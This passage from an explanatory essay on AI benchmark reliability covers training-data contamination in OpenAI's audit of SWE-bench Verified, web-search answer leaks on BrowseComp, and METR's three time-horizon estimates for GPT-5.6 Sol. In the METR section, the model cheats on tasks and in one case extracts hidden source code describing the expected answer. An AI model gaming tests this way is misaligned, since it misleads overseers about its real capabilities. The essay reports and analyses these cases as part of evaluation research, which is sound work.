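New questions can also remove the ambiguity. If the evaluators write 20 questions that the model cannot have seen, and it solves 16, the result favours an ability of 80 per cent over 50 per cent by a factor of 47. These 20 questions are more informative here than a thousand old ones because s cannot affect them. In this example and the one about test recognition, evidence that narrows the set can outweigh much more data of the original kind.

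### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, each based on a real fault that someone later fixed. OpenAI released it in 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores.

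OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to test whether they had seen the problems in training. For each problem, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could have learned only in training. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some problems, all three models could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

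OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included a reference to the parameter's appearance in a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are 6.2 per cent of the set, but exposure may have helped with many ordinary problems too. The audit shows that s is above zero for each model but does not provide the upper limit on s that made the ratio 9,400 in the example.

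The audit also found errors that lower scores. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Many of the automatic checks required details that a correct solution doesn't need, or functions that the problem statement didn't mention.

That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best score had already reached 80.9. A score of 80 could therefore come from a weaker model that had seen many answers, or from an excellent one that lost points only because of faulty checks. OpenAI concludes that recent improvements increasingly reflect exposure during training. The audit gives reason to distrust small gains near the top, but it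 does not show how much of any particular score is due to exposure.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of exposure. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its problems are broken.

Answers can also leak during a test, when a model can search the web. These leaks are easier to correct because the developer has a record of the searches. Anthropic found 11 problems in a web-research test, BrowseComp, that a Claude Opus 4.6 system had solved in unintended ways. After the company blocked the leaks and repeated those problems, the system still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by less than one percentage point. The range of possible corrections is therefore narrow enough to ignore, if Anthropic found most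 of the leaks.

### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR usually summarizes a model's capabilities by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published three estimates of the horizon.

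| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first row assumes that the model would have failed every task it cheated on if it hadn't cheated, and the last row assumes that it would have solved them all. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, whereas the confidence interval for the standard method spans a factor of 8. The uncertainty about how the model would have performed without cheating is therefore larger than the statistical uncertainty in the standard method.

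The three figures are not strict limits either. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success in every row, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. The highest figure is also far above the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Publishing all three figures, rather than only the standard one, lets readers see which conclusions depend on the scoring. Sol's horizon is above one hour in every row, but not always above 24 hours. METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

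If METR ran more attempts at the same tasks, it would still have to choose how to score the cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Testing Sol with clearer instructions and repaired tasks could therefore show whether it can solve the long problems without cheating, including those for which discarding the cheating attempts left no data.
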